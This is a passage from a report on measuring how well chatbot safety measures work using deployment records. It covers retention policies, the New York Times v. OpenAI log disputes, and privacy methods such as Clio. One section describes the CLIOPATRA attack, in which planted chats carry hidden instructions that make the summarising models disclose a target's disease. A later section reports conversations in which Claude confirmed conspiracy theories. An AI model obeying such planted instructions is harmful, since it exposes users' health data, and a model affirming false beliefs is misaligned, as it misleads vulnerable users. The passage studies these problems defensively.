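The argument is much weaker for rare and severe harm. If unsafe replies about suicide occur 5 times per 100,000 and a new model prevents a quarter of them, the same three days would produce about 25 cases in the group with the old model and 19 in the group with the new one. Chance could easily explain that gap. The company would have to withhold the better model from many more people, for much longer, to tell whether it helped.

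Wilder and Zhou recommend that, before such a trial, researchers publish the analysis plan and calculate how large an effect the trial could detect. They also advise randomising whole groups, such as schools or hospitals, when a system can't be confined to individuals. Scammers with many accounts pose the same problem, because they could move from filtered accounts to unfiltered ones and make the filter look better than it is. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials are poorly suited to measuring effects on a whole network, such as polarisation. A three-day delay also can't show whether scammers learn to evade the filter after a month.

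### Just above and just below the threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated Facebook's comment moderation without withholding it from anyone. Facebook's software scored every comment for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just above a threshold are nearly the same as those just below it, but Facebook treated them differently. Comparing the two groups, a method called regression discontinuity, therefore comes close to a randomised trial.

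The score did not fully determine what happened. Users could report a comment below the threshold, and other systems could spare one above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted

For example, suppose the share of content deleted jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, while later violations per user drop from 0.23 to 0.17. Dividing the change in violations (−0.06) by the change in the share deleted (0.5) gives an effect of −0.12 violations per deletion.

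The team analysed 412 million public comments by adults in the United States from June to August 2022. For each user, they took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and counted how many of that user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. Deleting a first-time offender's comment reduced this count by 0.12 over the next week, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. This effect lasted at least four weeks. Deletion also made people comment less, but that effect faded. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion also led to fewer violations by other people. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

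These results apply only to comments near the thresholds, and an obvious threat may provoke a different reaction. Near the upper threshold, comments that were not deleted were usually hidden, so the study may understate the effect of deleting a comment compared with leaving it alone. The outcome also depends on Facebook's own enforcement, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the software missed would look like one who had reformed.

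The scam filter blocks replies that score above 0.90, so an analyst with the stored scores could compare users whose replies scored 0.89 with users whose replies scored 0.91, and see who reworded the request and who gave up. The analyst should use each person's first attempt, as the Facebook team did, because scammers who keep rewording until a reply gets through would otherwise cluster just below 0.90 and make the two groups different.

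### When the comparison group gets a safety measure of its own

Even a randomised experiment can mislead if the company changes what the comparison group receives. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared them with users who kept Facebook's algorithm. In their 2023 article in *Science*, they reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower for users who kept the algorithm.

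Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's owner, Meta, made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. In separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy news's share of all news views fell by about 24% from 3 November. The comparison group therefore received a package of safety measures halfway through the experiment.

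A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithm's was 59. Had the emergency changes lowered the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm's share would have been about 78, which is 22% below the chronological feed's instead of 41%. The real correction is probably smaller, because only a little over half of the experiment remained after 3 November. The 24% also comes from a before-and-after comparison in the weeks around an election, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

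Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions and replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original article that a different algorithm might have changed the results. They are right that the random assignment still supports the comparison they made, but readers who wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm normally does could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

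Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the emergency changes. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. The full list of 63 emergency changes is not public, but *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, that gives dates for 12 of them. Facebook withdrew some of those 12 in late November or early December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

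With the full list, the experiment could also have been used to estimate what Facebook's safety measures achieved during the election. It ran for 40 days before 3 November, and many of the emergency changes affected how the algorithm ranked posts, which should have mattered much less to people with a chronological feed. Those people could have been the comparison group. An analyst could have subtracted the change in their exposure to untrustworthy news from the change among users with the algorithmic feed.

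## How long are records kept, and who decides?

Every design described so far needs records from before the change, and a company may delete them before anyone wants to use them. The company usually decides how long to keep them and sets that period in its retention policy. Users can shorten the period by deleting their chats, and some business customers can negotiate a contract under which the company stores nothing. A law or a court can require the company to keep records longer.

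### What the companies keep

These are the main retention periods in the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by late 2025. The API is how other firms' software connects to a model.

| Type of record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Five years if the user allows training on them, otherwise 30 days | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
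| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | Up to 30 more days | Deleted, except copies that human reviewers have seen, which Google keeps for up to three years |
| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Flagged content | No fixed limit | Up to two years | No separate period |
| Safeguard scores | No separate period | Up to seven years | No separate period |

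All three companies revise their terms often. An analyst needs the version that applied around the date of the safety measure, because that version determined which records were kept.

Keeping different records for different periods can cause more trouble than keeping them for short periods. Suppose an analyst opens Anthropic's records a year after a filter started. Flagged chats from before the filter would still exist, but unflagged chats from users who don't allow training would be gone. The analyst could count the flagged chats but wouldn't know how many chats there had been in total. Scores are kept longer than the flagged chats, so after three years an analyst could see whether high scores had become rarer but could no longer check whether the scores were right.

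Users can reverse a result by deleting chats. Suppose 40 of every 100,000 replies in May were scam messages, and users later delete half of the scam chats but only a tenth of the others. About 20 scam messages remain among 90,000 replies, a rate of 22 per 100,000. If a filter lowers the rate to 30 in June, and June's users haven't deleted anything yet, the filter will seem to have raised the rate.

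### Why 30 days is too short for a baseline

Suppose a company wants to compare the filter's first months with the twelve weeks before it, but deletes everything after 30 days. On the day the filter starts, the company has lost the data for 54 of those 84 days, and a month later it has lost the rest. To keep the whole baseline, it must start saving data at least 54 days before it switches on the filter. Emergency measures, such as X's restrictions on Grok, leave no time for that, so the company has to save some data routinely.

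The easiest record to keep is a weekly table of the number of replies and flagged replies for each region, user tier and model version. It contains no conversations, so a company can keep it for years with little risk to privacy. To rescore replies later, the company also has to keep a sample of the text.

The sample can be small if the harm is fairly common. A random 1% of the chatbot's ten million monthly replies is 100,000 replies, of which about 40 would be scam messages. If the filter halved the rate, the next month's sample would contain about 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times. A sample of this size could not reliably detect a 25% drop, from 40 to 30.

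A company can also keep records in a form that is hard to use. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses ChatGPT conversations before moving them to long-term storage. Nobody can search the text until an engineer decompresses it, and only a few details, such as the date, stay visible.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to approved business customers, which may handle medical records or trade secrets. The provider then can't regrade these customers' conversations or replay them with a new model. Rates measured from other customers' conversations may be a poor substitute, since a bank with such a contract probably uses the model differently from a student with a free account.

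Anthropic's terms allow it to keep the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers. The results show how often a filter flagged text, but not whether it flagged the right text. If the customer keeps its own logs, the customer has the conversations and the provider has the filter's scores and version history. Someone would have to combine these records to estimate the filter's effect.

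A court cannot fill this gap afterwards. When a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to stop deleting data, the company told customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for sorting job applications or assessing credit. Ordinary chatbots generally do not count as high-risk. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, especially one on data protection, provides otherwise.

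These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Six months is long enough for a modest evaluation. An analyst who wants twelve weeks of logs from before a change has about fourteen weeks after it to copy them before the oldest are deleted. But Article 12 does not list the fields that most systems must record, so a log could comply and still lack the filter's score or the user's test group.

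The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes, for ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its signatories agree to document their models' evaluations and safety measures and to keep these documents for ten years. The code sets no minimum period for keeping users' conversations.

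The ten-year rules therefore preserve part of a change log but no baseline. In 2035, someone could look up which safety measures a company had described for a model, but not how often the model gave harmful replies before a particular measure was introduced. Only the six-month rule would preserve that kind of evidence, and it does not cover the typical chatbot.

### A lawsuit over old conversations

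In the best-known dispute over chatbot records, judges overrode OpenAI's choices about which records to keep. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news publishers and book authors brought similar cases. One issue in these cases is how often ChatGPT reproduces protected text in its replies, which the parties call regurgitation. OpenAI built a filter to block regurgitation, so ChatGPT's old logs are also evidence about that safeguard.

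The filter's start date is not entirely clear. The publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), describe an OpenAI programme called Project Giraffe that built the filter and tested models for regurgitation, but their public filing blacks out many details. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) relays the allegation that OpenAI introduced the filter shortly after the Times sued, which would be around the beginning of 2024.

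On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order included chats users had asked OpenAI to erase. Wang refused to narrow the order a few days later. The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, with an exception for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

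This order came more than a year too late for anyone judging the filter. OpenAI keeps data marked for deletion for 30 days, so the order could at best preserve deleted chats from mid-April 2025 onwards, but the filter had apparently been running since early 2024. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete logs after the order. OpenAI called the allegations in their motion "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

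### The 20 million conversations

The two sides also argued about how many of the surviving conversations OpenAI should retrieve. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to the law firm Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024.

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers wanted the whole sample. Judge Wang sided with them in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

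OpenAI argued that the conversations belonged to people who had no part in the case and no chance to object. Its de-identification removed names and contact details, but not details such as a person's finances or immigration status. The publishers' own expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI suggested finding these by searching for matching strings of words, and using classifiers to describe the rest without showing anyone the text. It added that the Times had so far successfully refused to hand over its own staff's chat logs for similar reasons.

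Judge Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere, but considered them sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, de-identification, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the data. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises Judge Stein's reasons for agreeing. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their messages to the company voluntarily. OpenAI had also cited no case that obliged a court to choose the least burdensome option. Conversations without copied text were relevant too, because they could support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

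An evaluator of the filter would face a similar choice. Since everyone knew the total, OpenAI's proposal would have been enough to calculate a rate, but only if its search had found the right conversations. National Law Review notes that when one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. Reading a small random sample of the unmatched conversations would not solve this, because even if the search missed every relevant case and there were 60 per million, a sample of 5,000 would probably contain none.

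De-identification then made the data hard to use. In December 2025, OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about five months after the publishers had chosen the conversations. The publishers say it still hides many of their names and web domains.

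### The logs from before the filter

On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. The two sides were to agree on how to de-identify them, according to the order as quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that all 88 million predate the filter.

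In *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) described the conversations as "recently discovered", but OpenAI had collected the larger set by June 2023. According to News Plaintiffs, Project Giraffe's staff had removed identifying details from it and used such collections in their tests. So the older baseline survived because engineers had saved a sample for their own work, not because a retention rule required it.

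OpenAI said in May 2026 that the 78 million conversations had been available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025. The publishers reply that OpenAI had either hidden the data or failed to notice that it had provided it. In July they asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million at all, and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying. They also want OpenAI to pay for their efforts to get the evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

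No ruling on that request appears to have followed. On 23 October, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This does not directly contradict the publishers' earlier estimate of 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, because a conversation can be relevant without containing a verbatim copy. Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) that in early November the publishers were still waiting to learn whether the court would decide parts of the case without a trial.

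### What a comparison of the logs could show

The 20 million conversations span the filter's apparent start, so they may already include conversations from before and after it. The two periods are convenient to compare because one procedure produced the whole sample. But 24 cases in two years is one a month, far too few to estimate a trend.

Suppose half of the conversations came from before the filter, and 18 of the 24 cases were among them. The rate would have fallen by two-thirds, from 1.8 to 0.6 per million. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, so the analyst would have reasonable evidence of a fall. If just one more case had come after the filter, making the split 17 to 7, the evidence would be doubtful.

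The 78 million older conversations would contain about 140 cases at 1.8 per million, which would make the baseline much more precise. But there would still be only six cases after the filter, and that number could easily have been three or eleven by chance. The fall in the rate could therefore be anything from about a quarter to almost nine-tenths. Narrowing that range would require more conversations from after the filter, which OpenAI could supply by decompressing more of its stored logs.

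A bigger problem is that the older collections differ from the newer sample. OpenAI described the older ones as "non-representative, incomplete sources of user data" when it opposed handing them over. It also replaced about 1.7 million of the conversations that the publishers had chosen for the newer sample, more than a million of them because it had deleted the originals. The publishers argue that these replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. They also say that the older collections contain no such conversations, so an analyst should exclude web-search conversations from the newer sample before comparing the two.

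The redactions could also create a false effect. A search for copied text looks for long strings of matching words, and a single redacted name can break a string in two. If OpenAI removed more words from the newer conversations than from the older ones, the search would find fewer copies after the filter even if the filter did nothing. Applying the same redactions to both collections and then running the same search on both would solve this.

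Even then, the comparison would not isolate the filter's effect. OpenAI released new models between 2023 and late 2024, and the lawsuit may have prompted people to test whether ChatGPT would recite articles. An analyst would need to know which model version produced each reply and what the filter did. OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, so even finding out what the logs recorded could be difficult.

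The older logs may be more useful for a different test. OpenAI could run the filter over all 78 million conversations and count how many copied passages and how many harmless replies it would have blocked. The model, the users and the redactions would be the same with and without the filter, so they could not cause any difference. The filter would have to work on the redacted text, or OpenAI would have to find the originals. Like any replay, the test would not show what users would have done after a block.

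## How can conversations be studied without exposing the people in them?

Old ChatGPT logs make a good baseline for the same reasons that users might object to anyone reading them. An analyst judging a safety measure wants records that go back months, contain the full text and show which conversations came from the same person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits all of this through three of its principles:

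- Purpose limitation: a company must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones.
- Data minimisation: it may use only the data that the purpose requires.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires.

The limits are looser for scientific research. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* in April 2026. Under the draft, regulators presume that research is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. The company may also store the data for longer, and may refuse a request to erase it if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

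Article 89 of the GDPR makes these freedoms conditional on safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose, and otherwise data in which codes replace names. They may use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary.

European law therefore doesn't forbid a company from keeping a sample of conversations for a year to evaluate a filter, as long as the evaluation counts as research. The GDPR defines research broadly and includes privately funded work, but the EDPB expects it to be "genuinely scientific" and to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field. A study with a published plan would be more likely to qualify than a routine product check. Many of the conversations that matter most for safety are about mental health, and health data needs a further justification, such as the person's explicit consent or a specific law.

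### Why removing names is not enough

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that could make its logs anonymous would be free of these limits. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. Data that fails any of these tests needs further analysis before anyone can treat it as anonymous.

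A long personal conversation can easily identify the user even if it contains no name. For example, a user might mention being a nurse, having twins and having moved from Portugal to a town of 20,000 people. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 200 came from Portugal, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit all three by chance is 0.02, so a resident who does fit is almost certainly the user.

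Linking a user's conversations makes the user easier to identify. The EDPB treats everything known to belong to one person as a single record, and detailed records are easier to trace to a person. An analyst who links a blocked user's next ten conversations to see whether the user tried again also collects any details in them that could help identify the user.

Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts do not identify anyone by themselves, and whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what it could find out. A chatbot company that still has the original conversations and account details can usually identify people whom an outside university could not.

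### Summaries instead of conversations

Software that deletes names, addresses and similar details is the least disruptive protection, because it leaves most of the text for a grader to score. But it misses indirect clues like the nurse's, and stricter settings remove words that the analysis needs, as happened with the redactions in the ChatGPT copyright case.

Anthropic's Clio gives analysts descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

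1. A model reads each conversation in a random sample and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and sorts the answers into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
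5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. A model arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final descriptions contained such information. A model also made these judgments, but it had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

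Clio can show where a safeguard fails without anyone reading the chats. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's ratings for each cluster of conversations. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, but wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. When Anthropic investigates abuse, however, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final check because they would hide the accounts it is looking for. A few authorised staff can then trace results to accounts.

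### What the summaries cost an evaluator

A smaller cluster of scam requests in Clio doesn't show that a filter worked, because a cluster can also shrink when the software divides the conversations differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which calls the tool by its new name, Anthropic Insights, warns that two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. A cluster's description also tends to reflect its most worrying members, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice".

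Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. For the scam filter, a model could answer the same question about every sampled conversation from May and June with "yes", "no" or "unclear". But nobody can check those answers by reading the conversations. In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) had outside researchers try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users, who use the chatbot differently. The accuracy figures in the original Clio paper are for questions about a conversation's topic, not about how the model behaved or how the user felt, so they don't show how accurate the scam filter answers would be.

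Clio's privacy rules also prevent some of the best study designs. The 2024 version did not support analysis by location, so an analyst could not use it to compare Canada with Australia. Anthropic's outside studies each draw a new random sample, and the company says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks before following people over time. An analyst can therefore compare rates between two months but cannot see what users did after being blocked.

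Minimum group sizes cause a further problem when harm is rare. Suppose an analyst samples 250,000 conversations from before a safety measure and another 250,000 from after it, and the software hides any category with fewer than 50. The first sample has 80 conversations containing the harm. If the measure halves the rate, the second has about 40, and the software hides the category. The analyst can tell only that the number fell below 50, so the fall could be anything from 39% to 100%. A larger sample would solve this, but Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially.

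### How an attacker could use the minimum

A minimum group size does not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio. The targets were invented medical chats, mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that mention the known details, so that Clio groups them with the target's chat. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the models to copy medical details into the cluster's description. Clio discards clusters that are too small, so it publishes the description only if the target's chat brings the cluster to 50. The attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right.

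That percentage assumes that the target's chat and the planted ones are all in the data, which is unlikely in a real study. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 400, an attacker would need to plant about 20,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Anthropic also says that it publishes the dates of a sample only afterwards and that staff review every description. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed.

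Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's details in advance. They are right that Clio's protection depends partly on the attack being impractical, which it probably is at present for most targets.

### Working on the full records in a closed room

An evaluator who needs individual records can use a secure analysis room, which is usually a closed computer system. The evaluator works with the full records inside it but can take out only results that someone has checked. The EDPB lists such environments among the safeguards for research.

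A secure room restricts the analysis least of all these options. The analyst can link a user's conversations, use the filter's scores and check a grader's output against the text. But the records remain personal data, so the rules on purpose and storage still apply, and people in the room can read the conversations.

Checking every result also takes time. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over many rounds, sometimes for weeks. The company judged that reviewing each round separately for privacy would have made the outside studies infeasible.

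### Adding noise to a count

None of these methods gives a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise. For every possible result, it requires that

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7.

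Suppose a company publishes the number of users who received a flagged reply each week. Each user adds at most 1 to the count. To meet the requirement, the company can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 when ε = 1.

This noise is negligible for a count of 400, which already varies by about 20 from week to week by chance. But when the true count is 3, the published number will be off by 1.5 or more over a fifth of the time, so an analyst could not tell whether a safety measure had halved the harm. Breaking a count of 400 down by region, user tier and model version creates the same problem, since a hundred cells would hold only four users each on average.

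Repeated releases weaken the protection. Under the simplest rule, their ε values add up, so 52 weekly counts at ε = 1 give a total of 52 for someone who could appear in all of them. The factor of 2.7 then becomes a number with 23 digits, which is no meaningful limit. The company can keep the total at 1 by adding more noise or by publishing less:

| What the company publishes | Total ε | Standard deviation of the noise in each count |
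|---|---|---|
| 52 weekly counts at ε = 1 | 52 | 1.4 |
| 52 weekly counts at ε = 1/52 | 1 | 74 |
| One count before the measure and one after, at ε = 1/2 | 1 | 2.8 |

The last plan gives an accurate comparison with little loss of privacy, but it omits the earlier trend, so nobody outside the company could fit an interrupted time series. The company could instead fit one to the exact data and publish only the estimated effect, with suitable noise added.

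The limit of 1 per user also changes the outcome being measured, from the number of scam texts to the number of users who got any. A scammer who gets 500 scam texts from the AI in a week counts the same as someone who gets one. If a filter cut that scammer's total to 50, the published count would not change.

Differential privacy works best for numbers. Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions and relied on their tests instead. Annamalai and colleagues mention Urania, a system for analysing chats that offers a formal privacy guarantee.

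### A year of conversations with Claude

Anthropic has used Clio's methods to track a harm over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which a chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, or in which people left moral judgments or important personal decisions to it. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the person was worse off.

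The researchers started with 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. The main results were:

- The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million.
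- In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed.
- About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.
- Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

A single week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic had already deleted much of its older ordinary data. The researchers therefore used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because the company keeps rated conversations for longer. They graded the whole period with the same models and instructions, so a change of grader cannot explain the results.

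Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a more sudden jump. The researchers did not attribute the rise to any single cause.

One possible cause is a change in who gives ratings. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them because Claude failed at a simple task. Of the other 500, 20 show disempowerment potential, which is 2% of all rated conversations. If a better model cuts the failures to 200, only 700 ratings remain and the same 20 conversations make up 2.9%. The rate has risen by more than 40%, although the number of conversations with disempowerment potential has not changed. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. They also found that the rate rose within the riskiest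 subjects, such as relationships, so a shift between subjects cannot be the whole explanation.

Someone could judge a later safety measure meant to reduce disempowerment by grading a new random sample of conversations in the same way and comparing the rates with December's. The ratings data would be a poor substitute. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, so a measure that reduced that potential might also change how many people rate their conversations.

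### The people missing from the sample

Random samples have gaps too. The published Clio studies leave out business customers. For the pilot's study of Claude Code, Anthropic included only consumers who had agreed to let it train on their data, and OpenAI applied a similar rule when it replayed ChatGPT conversations. This respects people's choices, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree, since someone planning a scam, for example, has an obvious reason to refuse.

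Suppose the scam filter works on the users in the sample and not on the others, perhaps because the others know how to get around it. These are the flagged replies per 100,000:

| | Share of replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the sample | 80% | 30 | 15 |
| Users outside it | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Everyone | 100% | 40 | 28 |

The sample shows a fall of 50%, but the real fall is 30%. Collecting more conversations from the same users would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. A company could check for this error by comparing the filter's scores for users inside and outside the sample, if its terms let it keep scores for both. It would not need to read the excluded users' conversations.

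### The contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The contractors could not see usernames, but they could see a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, which sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and where they might live. Such a summary helps a reviewer understand a conversation, but could also help them work out who wrote it.

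OpenAI said that a model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information. On its page about the model, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after publication.

Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed that it does this for users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see certain personal information.

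People have good reasons to read some conversations, such as checking a grader's decisions. But users may reasonably object if they learn from a news report that people read their chats, especially since OpenAI had described those chats as "among the most sensitive information in your digital life" when it resisted giving them to the New York Times.

A company that removes names from data before sharing it must still tell people about the sharing. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. According to the European Data Protection Board, this applies even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had this duty to ChatGPT's users, though the case did not involve OpenAI.

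Lost trust can also skew the data, because users may opt out. Suppose an eighth of the replies in the sample go to users with 100 flagged replies per 100,000, and the rest go to users with 20 per 100,000. The average is 30. If the users with the higher rate read about the contractors and opt out, the average drops to 20, and a filter launched that week appears to have cut scams by a third. To avoid this, the analyst can limit the before-and-after comparison to users who allowed the use of their data throughout, as long as the company recorded when each user changed the setting.

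## Who outside the company can analyse the records?

Usually only a company's own staff can analyse its deployment records. To check their work, an outsider can use chats that people have made public, request data under a law, work inside the company, or ask the company to run an analysis and share only the totals. A court can also order disclosure, as in the copyright case against OpenAI, but mainly to the parties in a lawsuit.

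| Route | What an outsider can estimate | Who chooses the question | Who can hold back the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chats | How a chatbot answers a fixed set of old messages | The researcher | Nobody |
| Data request under EU law | Effects on real users, if the platform has the data | The researcher, with a regulator's approval | Nobody, but the platform can contest the request |
| Work inside the company | So far, mostly how models behave in training and internal use | The evaluator and the company together | The company, by redacting or delaying |
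| Queries that each company runs on its own data | Effects on real users across several companies | Whoever coordinates the queries | Depends on the rules, which nobody has written for AI |

### Replaying public chats

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their chats released without identifying details. In June 2026, OpenAI tested whether outsiders could replay these chats instead of private traffic (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). The researchers took about 100,000 of the conversations and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

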